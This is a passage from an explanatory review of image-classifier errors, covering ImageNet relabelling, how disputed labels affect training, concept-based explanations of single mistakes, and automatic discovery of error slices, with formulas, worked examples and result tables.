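| One listed class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% | 35.6% |
| Several listed classes, original label wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% | 29.8% |
| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% | not scored |

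Correcting the labels hardly changed EVA-02's score, which rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. About two thirds of its errors under the new labels are on images whose original label the annotators had replaced, though these make up only 9% of the images scored.

An earlier stage of the project helps explain this. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that only specialists can tell apart. Among the images that showed a listed object, the annotators rejected 2,972 of the original labels. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 had predicted the rejected label for about 1,800 of these, or 61%.

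A model can learn such mistakes if the training labels contain them too. OpenCLIP classified nearly a quarter of the training photographs in the class "tiger cat" as tigers, and the test photographs in that class also include tigers. A network that learns to call some tigers "tiger cats" will be scored as correct when the test labels contain the same mistake. Label errors can therefore hide a model's mistakes, as well as cause correct predictions to be counted as wrong.

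Reviewing only supposed errors cannot uncover such hidden mistakes. The panel in Vasudevan and colleagues' study could reclassify errors as correct but not the reverse, so ViT-3B's true accuracy is probably below 97.8%. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check images on which every model they considered agreed with a wrong label.

The share of images with several valid labels depends heavily on the instructions to annotators. It was 11 to 22% in earlier reviews and 33% in the latest one. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators for every visible object, but the result then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Annotators also interpret classes differently. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the test images had been covered by at least two earlier reviews, but that the reviews agreed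 on the labels for only 33%.

Images in action datasets can have even more valid labels. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) describes a relabelling of the 25,200 test photographs in imSitu, which originally had one verb each. Eight annotators produced an average of about 4.7 verbs per photograph.

### Do disputed labels harm training?

Contradictory labels can lower a model's accuracy on the affected images. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's test images also appear in the training data, always with a different label. ResNet-50 scored 26.9% on these test images. When they removed the duplicates from the training data and retrained the model, its accuracy on these images rose to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. About two thirds of the conflicting training labels they could check were acceptable answers, so many of these contradictions came from allowing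 only one label per image.

Disputed images can nevertheless make good training data. In the main dataset of *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, twelve volunteers classified each Kenyan wildlife photograph. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on 700 images of each of 17 species, using three thresholds for accepting a label: agreement among all twelve volunteers (100%), at least eleven (90%) or at least eight (66%). An expert labelled the roughly 10,000 test images.

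The study measured the difficulty of a test image by the entropy of the volunteers' votes:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of votes for species i. H is 0 when all twelve volunteers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two species. Networks trained with the 66% threshold gained most on images with a high H. Those pretrained on ImageNet also did best on the easiest images.

The largest gain was for the helmeted guineafowl, the species that volunteers recognised least reliably. Part of this gain may come from having more distinct photographs. Only 351 guineafowl images had unanimous votes, so the researchers repeated 349 of them to reach 700. But buffalo also gained, and they had enough images at every threshold, so repetition can't explain the whole benefit. Photographs that volunteers disagree about often show distant, dark or partly hidden animals, so a network trained without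 them learns from fewer examples of such views.

The benefit had limits. In networks that hadn't first been trained on ImageNet, performance on elephants was worse at the 66% threshold. Training on disputed images from the Serengeti did not consistently improve performance on the Kenyan photographs. The study also left out the most disputed training images, since its lowest threshold required a two-thirds majority.

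### Lenient reviewers and remaining gaps

Reviewers may accept an answer partly because a model suggested it. The panel in Vasudevan and colleagues' study saw the model's answer and its confidence next to each image. In one case the model answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and accepted the answer. They were probably right, but few annotators would have checked so thoroughly if the model hadn't suggested "taxi".

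In a smaller study in their 2026 paper, Kisel and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the source of each suggestion. They asked annotators to reconsider images on which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, disagreed with the new labels. In about half of the difficult cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Their first labels may have been incomplete, or a plausible suggestion may have swayed them. Researchers could test this by mixing in plausible wrong answers and counting how many the annotators accept.

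Some gaps in accuracy also remain after the labels are corrected. Under the new labels, EfficientNetV2, another model trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 88.8% of images with one listed class, but only 79.0% of the 410 such images that show toys, drawings or other imitations of an object. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues compared did worse on these imitations, although some drops were small enough to be due to chance.

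### Remedies

Accepting several labels per image handles pictures that show many objects or materials such as velvet. It also makes some images easier to classify, because any of the accepted labels counts as correct. Volkov and colleagues therefore added a test on images cropped to contain only one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on these crops, compared with 91.4% on whole images, though some of the drop probably comes from losing the object's surroundings.

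Merging classes works for true synonyms, but it can unbalance the data. A merged class of laptops and notebooks would have 2,600 training images, twice as many as either class has now. Developers can avoid this by keeping both classes in training and accepting either name in the test. If one class contains another, they should accept the broader name for the narrower label but not the reverse. For example, they should accept "tusker" for an image labeled "African elephant", but not "African elephant" for an image labeled "tusker", because it may show a boar.

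For images on which people disagree, a dataset can record the votes instead of a single winner. Training then minimises

L = −Σ q_i log p_i

where q_i is the share of votes for class i and p_i is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two match. If eight volunteers vote for impala and four for Grant's gazelle, the model learns to answer "impala" with a probability of 67% instead of 100%. This preserves real uncertainty, but it also preserves any mistake the volunteers share. In the Kenyan photographs they tended to take the rare Grévy's zebra for the common plains zebra, and recording their votes would teach a model to do the same.

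## How can a single error be explained in terms of concepts?

Relabelling shows which supposed errors are real, but not why the classifier made them. *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) points out that developers usually look through the misclassified images and guess at the reasons. If a classifier misclassifies a zebra in a river as a crocodile, most people will blame the water, but the cause may be faint stripes or a blurred outline. Several methods for deciding between such guesses calculate how the classifier's output depends on properties that people can name.

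### Where the model looked

Heat maps, an older kind of explanation, colour each part of a picture according to how much it affected the classifier's answer. According to the review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), such techniques reveal only the relevant regions. If the map is brightest on a zebra's flank, the cause could be faint stripes, a grey hide or the shine of wet hair, because all of these occupy the same pixels.

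Covering up part of the picture has the same limitation. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) observe in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* that hiding a "snake body" removes almost the same pixels as hiding a "scaly texture". Other properties, such as blur, poor light or an odd camera angle, affect the whole picture, so there is no separate region to cover.

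Abid and colleagues give two examples in which a skin disease classifier mistook photographs of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin for other conditions. GradCAM++, a common heat map method, did not reveal that skin colour might be the problem, while their own method listed dark skin as a concept to remove. Two examples chosen by the method's inventors are weak evidence, but a heat map marks locations in an image, so it could hardly have shown a property that covers the whole picture.

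### From example pictures to a direction

A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as stripes, snow or blur. To explain an error with concepts, researchers need to know how the network represents them. Early work matched each concept to a single unit of the network. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers now mostly use directions in the embedding space, because a network spreads information about a concept over many units.

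Abid and colleagues' method, conceptual counterfactual explanations, begins with a library of 170 concepts, including objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). Each concept needs about 100 pictures that show it and 100 that don't. These pictures can come from a different dataset than the classifier's training data, so a developer can explain a downloaded model without having the data it was trained on.

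The next step is to run all these pictures through the classifier's encoder and collect their embeddings. For each concept, a support vector machine then finds a flat boundary that separates the embeddings of pictures with the concept from those without it. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the pictures with the concept, is the concept activation vector. With the vector c scaled to length 1, an embedding e lies at a distance from the boundary of

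d = c · e + φ

where φ is a constant that sets the boundary's position. A positive d means that the picture is on the side with the concept, and a larger d means more of it.

Abid and colleagues tested each concept's boundary on images not used to fit it, and kept the 168 concepts whose boundaries were at least 70% accurate. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the boundaries were 98% accurate for water, 95% for blurriness, 91% for stripes and 84% for snow. Those for "mouse" and "awning" fell below 70%. The boundaries need to be calculated only once for each classifier, and can then be used to explain any number of its errors.

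Some concepts take up more room in the embedding space than others, so equal steps along two vectors do not mean equal changes. The method therefore multiplies each vector by d_max, the largest distance among the example pictures. Adding one unit of redness then adds as much redness as the reddest example had.

### Searching for a correction

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in an input for the model to give another answer. Here the wanted answer is the correct class, y, and the changes are amounts of the concepts. Let w_i be the amount of concept i to add, with a negative number meaning removal, and let v_i be its scaled vector. The method looks for the amounts that minimise

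L(y, e + Σ w_i v_i) + α Σ |w_i| + β √(Σ w_i²)

L is the cross-entropy loss of the classifier's final layer on the changed embedding, so it falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The second term penalizes each unit of change and drives most amounts to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. The third term penalizes a large overall change. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

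Without further limits, the search could add snow to a picture already full of snow. The method therefore forbids adding a concept when d is positive and removing it when d is negative. It also caps additions at the largest amount seen among the examples:

w_i ≤ (d_max − d) / d_max

If d_max is 1 and the picture has d = −0.2 for stripes, the search can add up to 1.2 units of stripes. A similar limit applies to removal. These rules depend on the boundaries being accurate. The boundary for snow misclassified about one in six test pictures. If it misclassifies a picture of a dog as containing snow, the search can't add snow, even when the lack of snow caused the error.

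An invented case shows how the search works. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the score for "zebra" minus the score for "Dalmatian" is

lead = −u₁ + 2u₂

A photograph of a zebra has the embedding (1, 0), so zebra's lead is −1 and the classifier predicts "Dalmatian". One unit of stripes is (0, 1) and one unit of dots is (0.5, 0). Adding 0.6 units of stripes gives (1, 0.6) and a lead of +0.2, which corrects the error. Removing one full unit of dots gives (0.5, 0) and a lead of −0.5, so the prediction is still wrong.

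With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), which starts at 1.31. Adding the stripes lowers it to 0.60 with a penalty of 0.07, while removing the dots lowers it only to 0.97 with a larger penalty of 0.11. The search would continue past 0.6 units of stripes to the limit of 1.2, because more stripes still lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty. At the limit, the lead is 1.4 and removing dots would lower the loss by just under 0.1 per unit. This is less than the penalty of 0.1 per unit, so dots would get a score of exactly zero.

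Dots did contribute to this error, since each unit of them reduced the zebra's lead by 0.5. A concept can therefore score zero and still have contributed to an error, perhaps because a smaller change to another concept was enough to correct it.

Readers can also misread the signs of the scores. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou show a zebra that a classifier called an African crocodile with a probability of 78%. The scores were +0.43 for field and −0.79 for water, which means that adding some field or removing much of the water would make "zebra" more likely. The scores do not measure how much field or water is in the photograph, and they do not show why the classifier responds to water this way. It may have seen few zebras near water or many crocodiles in it, and only the training data can show which.

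### Errors with a known cause

To test the method on errors with a known cause, Abid and colleagues built 20 training sets of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants in which one animal always appeared with one other thing, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. For each set, they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On average, these classifiers were right on 82% of pictures that showed the affected animal with the thing it was paired with in training, and 50% of pictures that showed it without that thing. For dogs and snow, the figures were 76% and 12%.

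Abid and colleagues then explained 50 errors from each classifier, all on pictures without the planted concept. They counted how often that concept scored in the top three. They also ran the method on a control classifier trained on animals in varied settings.

| Method | Planted concept in top three | Typical rank of planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts picked at random | 2% | 83 |
| Full method, control classifier | 4% | 32 |
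| One concept at a time, biased classifiers | 91% | 2.0 |
| Full method, biased classifiers | 95% | 1.9 |

The method found the planted concept in 95% of cases and rarely reported it in the control, where nobody had planted it. (The control's results for the separate scenarios average 7% rather than 4%, but the difference hardly matters.) In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the concept never ranked in the control's top three. The exceptions were cats with cabinets (18%), dogs with horses (50%) and birds with water (66%). The bird result may be more than a false alarm, because birds often appear near water and a classifier can learn that link from ordinary photographs.

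The control tests only whether the method reports a planted bias where there is none. The control classifier also made errors, and the method produced concepts to explain them, but nobody could check those explanations because the true causes were unknown.

Searching over all concepts together found the planted concept only slightly more often than trying each one separately (95% against 91%). Most of the difference comes from the dogs with chairs, where the full method found the planted concept 98% of the time and the simpler one 36%. Both average 94% over the other 19 scenarios. The limits on adding and removing concepts matter more when a class appears with either of two concepts. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on dogs that appeared with either water or a bed. For a dog already standing in water, the simpler method suggested adding both water and a bed, while the full method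 ranked water much lower. They show this only on selected pictures.

Counting the top three concepts is a lenient standard. For the dogs with snow, the top two were sometimes "dog" and "muzzle". These don't help the developer understand the error, because a picture with more dog in it would of course look more like a dog to the classifier. A library that contains the names of the classes or their parts will produce such answers for almost any kind of error.

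A perfect link between an animal and its surroundings is also an extreme case. Abid and colleagues weakened the link by including the planted concept in only some of the training pictures of the animal. The method could still identify the concept in most scenarios when only about 20% of those pictures contained it. Weakening the link makes the test more relevant to data with slight, unnoticed imbalances, although the experimenters still knew what they were looking for.

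### Skin, lungs and green apples

The two medical studies used real errors. For the first, Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on 114 skin conditions, using a dataset of 16,577 photographs. They added eight concepts to the library, including dark skin, skin hair, zoom and several kinds of blur, most of them learned from only 25 pairs of pictures. The classifier misclassified 24 test photographs of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin, and for 23 of them, dark skin was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. The training data held 259 pictures of this condition on the lightest skin types, 137 on intermediate ones and 24 (under 6%) on the darkest.

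The scarcity of dark skin makes this explanation plausible. But the classifier was right on only 20% of all test photographs, so it made errors on most pictures of any kind. A stronger test would measure how often dark skin appears in the explanations for conditions with equal numbers of pictures of every skin type. If it appeared just as often there, scarcity within this one condition would not explain the result. For single photographs of other conditions, the method suggested less blur, less hair or a closer view, and a dermatologist judged these explanations plausible.

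The second study covered pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. A network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.903 on other X-rays from the same source and 0.779 on X-rays from Stanford. The NIH collection contains only frontal views, while Stanford's also includes side views. Abid and colleagues sampled 150 side views that the network had misclassified, and in every case "lateral view" had the most negative score of all the concepts.

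This result is striking, but the test included few plausible alternatives to "lateral view". Its library consisted of 120 everyday concepts, such as objects and textures, and about half a dozen medical ones. A side view differs from a frontal one in nearly every part of the picture, so it would be surprising if "brick" or "curtain" had scored higher. The study also explained only errors. If "lateral view" had an equally negative score on side views that the network got right, the score would show that the view lowers the network's confidence, but not why the network gets some side views wrong and others right.

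None of these studies used well-distributed training data. The animal classifiers were trained on deliberately biased pictures, the skin data had few images of dark skin, and the lung network was tested on a view absent from its training data. Their success therefore supports using the method for missing or skewed attributes, but is much weaker evidence for using it on classes that are hard for other reasons.

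For ordinary pretrained networks, Abid and colleagues offer single examples, such as the zebra, and an experiment in which they caused the errors. They took pictures of Granny Smith apples that SqueezeNet, a small network trained on ImageNet, classified correctly, and gradually turned them grey. As the green faded, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell and the score for adding greenness rose, and the network eventually classified one of the apples as a mortar. The average over 25 pictures followed this pattern, though a few pictures did not. Redness behaved similarly for a robin and a strawberry. The experimenters knew the cause of these errors because they had removed the colour. ImageNet's Granny Smith pictures are always in colour, so a grey apple is another case of unfamiliar input.

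### Concepts described in words

Collecting 200 pictures for every concept takes work, and the choice of pictures can bias the result. Later methods take their concepts from text. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe CounTEX, a method from 2023 that uses CLIP, which gives pictures and sentences embeddings in a common space. CounTEX finds the direction for a concept by subtracting the embedding of a neutral phrase from that of a specific one:

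direction for stripes = embedding("a photo of a striped object") − embedding("a photo of an object")

The method then searches for a weighted sum of concept directions that changes the classifier's answer, as Abid and colleagues did. A developer can now add a concept to the library by typing a phrase.

Baia and Cavallaro report that CounTEX worked well on pictures of animals and birds but poorly on photographs that people might want to keep private. Its explanations were nearly the same for many different pictures, changed too many concepts at once, and included things that the pictures did not show. Baia and Cavallaro were comparing CounTEX with their own method, so they had a reason to look for its weaknesses. The first failing is still worth watching for, because an explanation that fits every picture can't show what was special about one of them.

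Baia and Cavallaro's own method takes its concepts from the picture. A vision-language model describes the photograph, a language model reduces the description to tags, and the method removes up to three tags at a time to see whether the answer changes. For a picture of a driver's licence that a classifier had marked as private, one such set was "license, woman, issuing agency". Baia and Cavallaro applied the method to correct answers rather than errors. For errors it would have a serious gap, because tags from the picture can't include something that is missing from it, such as the stripes in the invented case.

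All these methods assume that adding directions is like adding properties. Baia and Cavallaro tested this assumption on the text side of a model similar to CLIP. They compared the embedding of two or three concepts written together with the sum of the concepts' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 for pairs and 0.53 for triples. Synonyms of "car" had an average similarity of 0.35, so 0.61 is fairly high but far from an exact match. Explanations that change several concepts at once are therefore less reliable.

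### Editing the picture

A changed embedding may not correspond to any picture that could exist. Other methods avoid this by editing an image until the classifier changes its answer, so that a person can look at the result. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with image generators, which build a picture from a list of numbers. The method searches for a change to these numbers that flips the classifier's answer on many generated pictures.

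Wang, Li and colleagues search for an edit to the picture that changes the classifier's answer. They require that CLIP still assign the edited picture to its original class, and they penalise large or unnecessary changes. Without the CLIP requirement, the search simply changed the person's apparent gender. To describe a successful edit in words, they subtract the CLIP embedding of the original picture from that of the edited one and look for the phrase that best matches the difference.

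They tested the method on classifiers with planted biases. One learned gender from pictures of 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women, 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. The two classes were equal in size, but expression matched the label 99% of the time. The edits changed the smile, and the best-matching phrase was "smiling". For an eyeglasses classifier trained in the same way, the best match was lipstick.

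For a classifier of age, the planted attribute, bangs, ranked second to brown hair. Wang, Li and colleagues found that about 86% of the brown-haired people in the data are labelled young and concluded that they had discovered a second, unplanned correlation. They may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people with other hair colours are labelled young.

They also examined a cat-and-dog classifier in which they had planted nothing. Two different generators and an earlier method, ZOOM, agreed on several attributes, including green or mismatched eyes, vertical pupils, dark fur and pointed ears. ZOOM also relies on CLIP, so it could make the same mistakes, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Sensitivity to an attribute isn't a fault by itself. Vertical pupils distinguish cats from dogs, so a classifier that changes its answer when they change may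 be working correctly.

These edits mostly show how to cause an error rather than why one occurred, since the search starts from generated pictures and looks for changes that mislead the classifier. A developer could start from a real misclassified photograph, but the generator would first have to reproduce it. Baia and Cavallaro list other drawbacks of such generators, including their cost, visible flaws, missing objects and their own biases. The words matched to each edit are also approximate. For edits that added lipstick, "lipstick" had a similarity score of 0.127 and "lip gloss" 0.102, but the plainly wrong "bleeding lips" still scored 0.090.

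### Phrases that support the wrong answer

Yamauchi and colleagues ask which phrases describe evidence for the answer the classifier actually gave. Their method, FaithTrace, first learns a linear translation from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's, using a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures. For a given photograph and phrase, it then finds the direction in the classifier's own space that most quickly makes the translated embedding more similar to the phrase. Call this direction v, scaled to length 1. The phrase's influence on class y is the directional derivative

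influence = ∇f_y · v

which is the rate at which the score for y rises as the embedding moves along v. In a network with the usual final layer, ∇f_y is just the list of weights w_y, so the influence is the part of v that points the same way as the weights.

A language model generates 100 phrases describing features typical of the predicted class, and a vision-language model generates 30 describing features it detects in the photograph. FaithTrace reports the phrases with the greatest influence. For a jay that a network misclassified as a little blue heron, the reported phrase was "wetland habitat".

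This can give a different answer from conceptual counterfactuals, as the invented zebra shows. Dalmatian's lead over zebra is u₁ − 2u₂, which rises by 1 for each unit step in the dots direction and falls by 2 for each unit step in the stripes direction. An explanation of why the classifier answered "Dalmatian" would therefore cite dots, although removing a full unit of them would not correct the error. A counterfactual explanation would cite stripes, because adding them would make the classifier answer "zebra". A developer who wants to repair the classifier probably needs both explanations.

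Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified ImageNet photographs for each of five networks. They compared it with randomly chosen phrases and two earlier methods, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases most similar to the translated embedding, while TEXTER compares phrases with an artificial picture of the features that mattered to the decision. The table shows how often the top three phrases had a negative influence, meaning they described evidence against the predicted class. DINO is a way of pretraining an encoder without labels.

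| Phrases with negative influence (%) | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65 | 29 | 28 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 71 | 25 | 18 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 with DINO | 59 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| ViT | 66 | 27 | 28 | 0 |
| ViT-S/8 with DINO | 74 | 50 | 62 | 2 |

FaithTrace's column was nearly certain to have no negative values, because the method chooses phrases by the same score used to evaluate them. A negative value could appear only if fewer than three of the 130 phrases had a positive influence. The other columns are more informative. They show that Text-To-Concept and TEXTER often produced phrases that fit the picture but did not support the classifier's answer, at least by this score.

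In a second test, Yamauchi and colleagues moved the embedding by 1 to 32% of its length along each phrase's direction. They measured the change in the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For the misclassified photographs, FaithTrace's phrases had the largest effect on every network. On ResNet-50, however, the average change over the six step sizes was only about 0.02 when the embedding moved towards the phrase and 0.03 when it moved away, so the most influential phrase in a list is not necessarily the reason for the error.

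### What each cause leaves visible

When a class is hard because its members vary, a concept explanation can describe how one picture differs from the rest, for example by its faint stripes, blur or unusual view. It can't show whether the training data had too few such pictures or the encoder failed to learn from the ones there were. In the skin study, Abid and colleagues had to count the photographs to learn that dark skin was scarce.

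Neglect during training is much harder to detect this way. Difficulty amplification appears only when several models are compared, so no explanation of one model's error could reveal it. The method can also fail to name the property that the classifier missed. If training never taught the encoder to represent stripes, no boundary will separate striped pictures from plain ones, and the concept will fall below the 70% threshold and drop out of the library. The tests on animals avoided this problem because their encoder had already learned to represent snow and keyboards from ImageNet.

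Concept-based explanations are most promising for attributes that nobody counted, since a developer can look up a suspect concept, such as snow, without having recorded it in the training data. Combinations of attributes are harder to explain. Lee and colleagues note that finding "fluffy" and "ear" in a picture doesn't mean the ear is fluffy. In the cows and camels example, the concept library would probably need a separate entry for grass by day.

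The counterfactual method fails when the label is wrong, because it treats the given label as the correct answer. For the suspension bridge labelled "pier", it would search for concepts that make the bridge more like a pier and report them as if the classifier had made a mistake. Blur causes a subtler problem. Removing it may be the correct fix for a picture that could show either a fox or a dog, but this does not establish whether a better classifier could have recognised the animal despite the blur.

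A search can return only concepts that are in its library. Abid and colleagues repeated their 20 scenarios after deleting the planted concept each time. For dogs that always appeared with beds, the top five concepts were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, some of which are close to the right answer. For dogs with snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. Abid and colleagues regard such lists as hints in almost all the scenarios, and "mountain" might lead someone to think of snow. But they already knew the answer, and a developer who didn't could as easily blame cars and collect more pictures of dogs next to them.

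## How are errors with a shared cause found and described?

The developer who blamed cars for one misclassified dog could check that guess against the classifier's other errors. If most of the misclassified dogs stand in snow and few stand near cars, the guess was wrong. Checking by hand is slow, and *Domino* warns that it can lead to confirmation bias, because people tend to notice the pictures that fit their first idea. Slice discovery automates the search. A program takes labelled examples and the classifier's predictions, looks for error slices, and describes what the examples in each slice have in common.

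Developers look for errors with a shared cause in a validation set, which is labelled data that the classifier did not train on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any errors there to group.

If a dataset records the weather in each photograph, a developer can sort the photographs by weather and compare accuracies without a search program. With balanced data, the developer has usually done this for every recorded attribute, so any remaining slice has no label to sort by. For example, a classifier can fail on every hairless cat when no label in the dataset distinguishes them from other cats.

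### Early methods

*The Spotlight* (2021) searches a network's embedding space for regions where many examples lie close together and the loss is high. It returns the examples from such a region, and a person has to work out what they share. The network can still have systematic errors if the search finds nothing. For example, if the network never learned to represent hairlessness, it might scatter the embeddings of hairless cats among those of other animals, so they would form no dense region.

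*Domino* uses the joint image-text embeddings of models such as CLIP. It fits a mixture model, which treats the embeddings as overlapping clusters and estimates the centre and spread of each. The model is fitted to the true classes and the classifier's predictions as well as the embeddings, so it favours clusters whose members fail in the same way. A mixture model fitted to the embeddings alone could group misclassified cats with similar cats that the classifier got right.

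To name a cloud, Domino scores each phrase on a prepared list:

score = t · (s − c)

Here t is the embedding of the phrase, s is the average embedding of the slice, and c is the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without subtracting c, "a photo of a cat" might score highest for any group of cats.

Domino was tested in 1,235 settings, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contained a known slice of the data on which the model did badly. The slice was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or lacked an attribute that usually went with the class. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. It produced the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

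A miss can be hard to interpret because Domino may have found a weakness that nobody planted, so the researchers also used simulated models whose other errors were random. They fitted Domino on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so its successes carry over to new examples. But the three kinds of slice correspond only to uncounted attributes and bad labels, so the 36% doesn't measure how well Domino would find groups that are hard because they are varied or because training neglected them.

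*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, by Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), uses a simpler method. According to *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, by Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), it fits a linear classifier in a space shared by images and text, and treats the result as a direction of failure. For each class, the classifier separates the images that the model got right from those it got wrong. This resembles fitting a concept activation vector, with "wrong" and "right" in place of "striped" and "plain". Because a linear classifier gives only one direction per class, that direction may mix different failures, such as those on hairless cats and those on cats in snow.

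### Naming before grouping

These methods form groups first and look for names afterwards. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which such groups often had no clear common property. HiBug2 instead starts by tagging every picture with a model that handles images and text, then looks for combinations of tags for which the classifier's accuracy is low. Every group therefore has a name from the start, but the name can only include properties that are among the tags.

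The number of groups grows quickly as tags are combined. Specifying up to three of 39 yes-or-no tags gives about 76,000 groups, and some of them will have low accuracy by chance.

*CB-SLICE* also starts from named properties, but it takes them from the classifier's own predictions. It requires a concept bottleneck model. In this model, a concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as "black bill" or "lake", is in the picture. A label predictor then chooses the class using only these predictions. People or another model must label the concepts in each training picture.

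Because the class depends only on the concepts, a developer can overwrite one concept prediction, which is called an intervention, and see how the predicted class changes. If a model classifies a land bird as a water bird, and changing "medium size" from yes to no corrects the prediction, the size prediction contributed to the error. An intervention changes a value that the model uses, whereas a concept activation vector only approximates how the network represents a concept.

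### How CB-SLICE forms and names groups

CB-SLICE first selects the concepts that most influence the wrong answers. For one misclassified picture, the score of concept i is

T_i = (1 − c_i) × D(y₀ ‖ y) + c_i × D(y₁ ‖ y)

where c_i is the probability the encoder gives the concept, y is the set of class probabilities the model originally predicted, and y₀ and y₁ are the probabilities after an intervention sets the concept to absent or present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

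The label predictor in these experiments receives each concept as a plain yes or no, so setting a concept to its predicted value changes nothing, and one term of the score is always zero. For example, suppose a model gives "water bird" a probability of 80%, and removing "medium size" lowers this to 30%. D is then 0.58. If the encoder gave "medium size" a probability of 60%, the score is 0.4 × 0.58, or 0.23. If it gave 99%, the score is 0.01 × 0.58, or about 0.006.

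The score is therefore highest for influential concepts about which the encoder is unsure. A concept that the encoder confidently gets wrong can contribute just as much to the error and still score close to zero. The score also does not depend on whether the concept was present, or whether the intervention moved the answer towards the right class. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

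Next, it groups the misclassified pictures. It converts each concept probability to a logit, ln(c / (1 − c)), which turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6. It then fits a mixture model to the logits by minimising

L = L_mixture + λ × (L_true + L_predicted)

L_mixture is low when the clouds fit the data well. L_true is low when a picture's group is enough to predict which concepts the picture actually shows, and L_predicted is low when the group is enough to predict the encoder's output for those concepts. λ sets the weight of these two terms. Together they favour groups such as small birds that the encoder classified as medium-sized.

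To name a group, CB-SLICE intervenes on each concept again, this time measuring how much the probability of belonging to the group changes. The five concepts with the largest average effect become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted. Keywords are therefore concepts that affect group membership, not necessarily the ones that caused the errors. For example, "lake" could be a keyword for a group of birds even if removing it would correct none of the errors.

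Finally, the program ranks the groups by

informativeness = ρ × ½ × [M + (1 + S)/2]

M is 1 if the model gives every member of the group the same wrong answer, and 0 if the wrong answers spread evenly over all classes. S is the average cosine similarity between the members and the group's centre, and ρ lowers the score of very small groups. M is less useful when there are only two classes, because the model can mistake each class only for the other. Three of the four datasets in the experiments have two classes.

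### How well it recovered known slices

Each dataset has two known slices. In Waterbirds, they are land birds on water and water birds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the model sorts by sex, one slice is blond men. The paper describes the other as women with heavy makeup, but in its accuracy figures, the models fail on women without lipstick. MetaShift's training set has 895 cats and 895 dogs, and half of all the pictures were taken indoors. But 745 of the cats are indoors and 745 of the dogs are outdoors, and the slices are the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, each picture shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the class is their sum. One slice is the rare pair 2 and 2. The pair 1 and 1 is usually red in training, and the other slice is that pair when it isn't red.

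The paper compares CB-SLICE with Spotlight, Domino, HiBug2, k-means (which groups by distance alone) and GEORGE, which clusters a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings within each class. Each cell of the table gives the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice, followed by the share of the whole group that does. All results are for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other.

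| Share from the known slice (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78 / 70 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 76 | 95 / 90 |
| Domino | 72 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 70 / 51 | 44 / 20 |
| HiBug2 | 20 / 25 | 55 / 51 | 60 / 49 | 50 / 56 |
| GEORGE | 22 / 13 | 49 / 17 | 83 / 69 | 17 / 9 |
| k-means | 11 / 3 | 17 / 13 | 21 / 16 | 5 / 8 |
| Spotlight | 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 1 |

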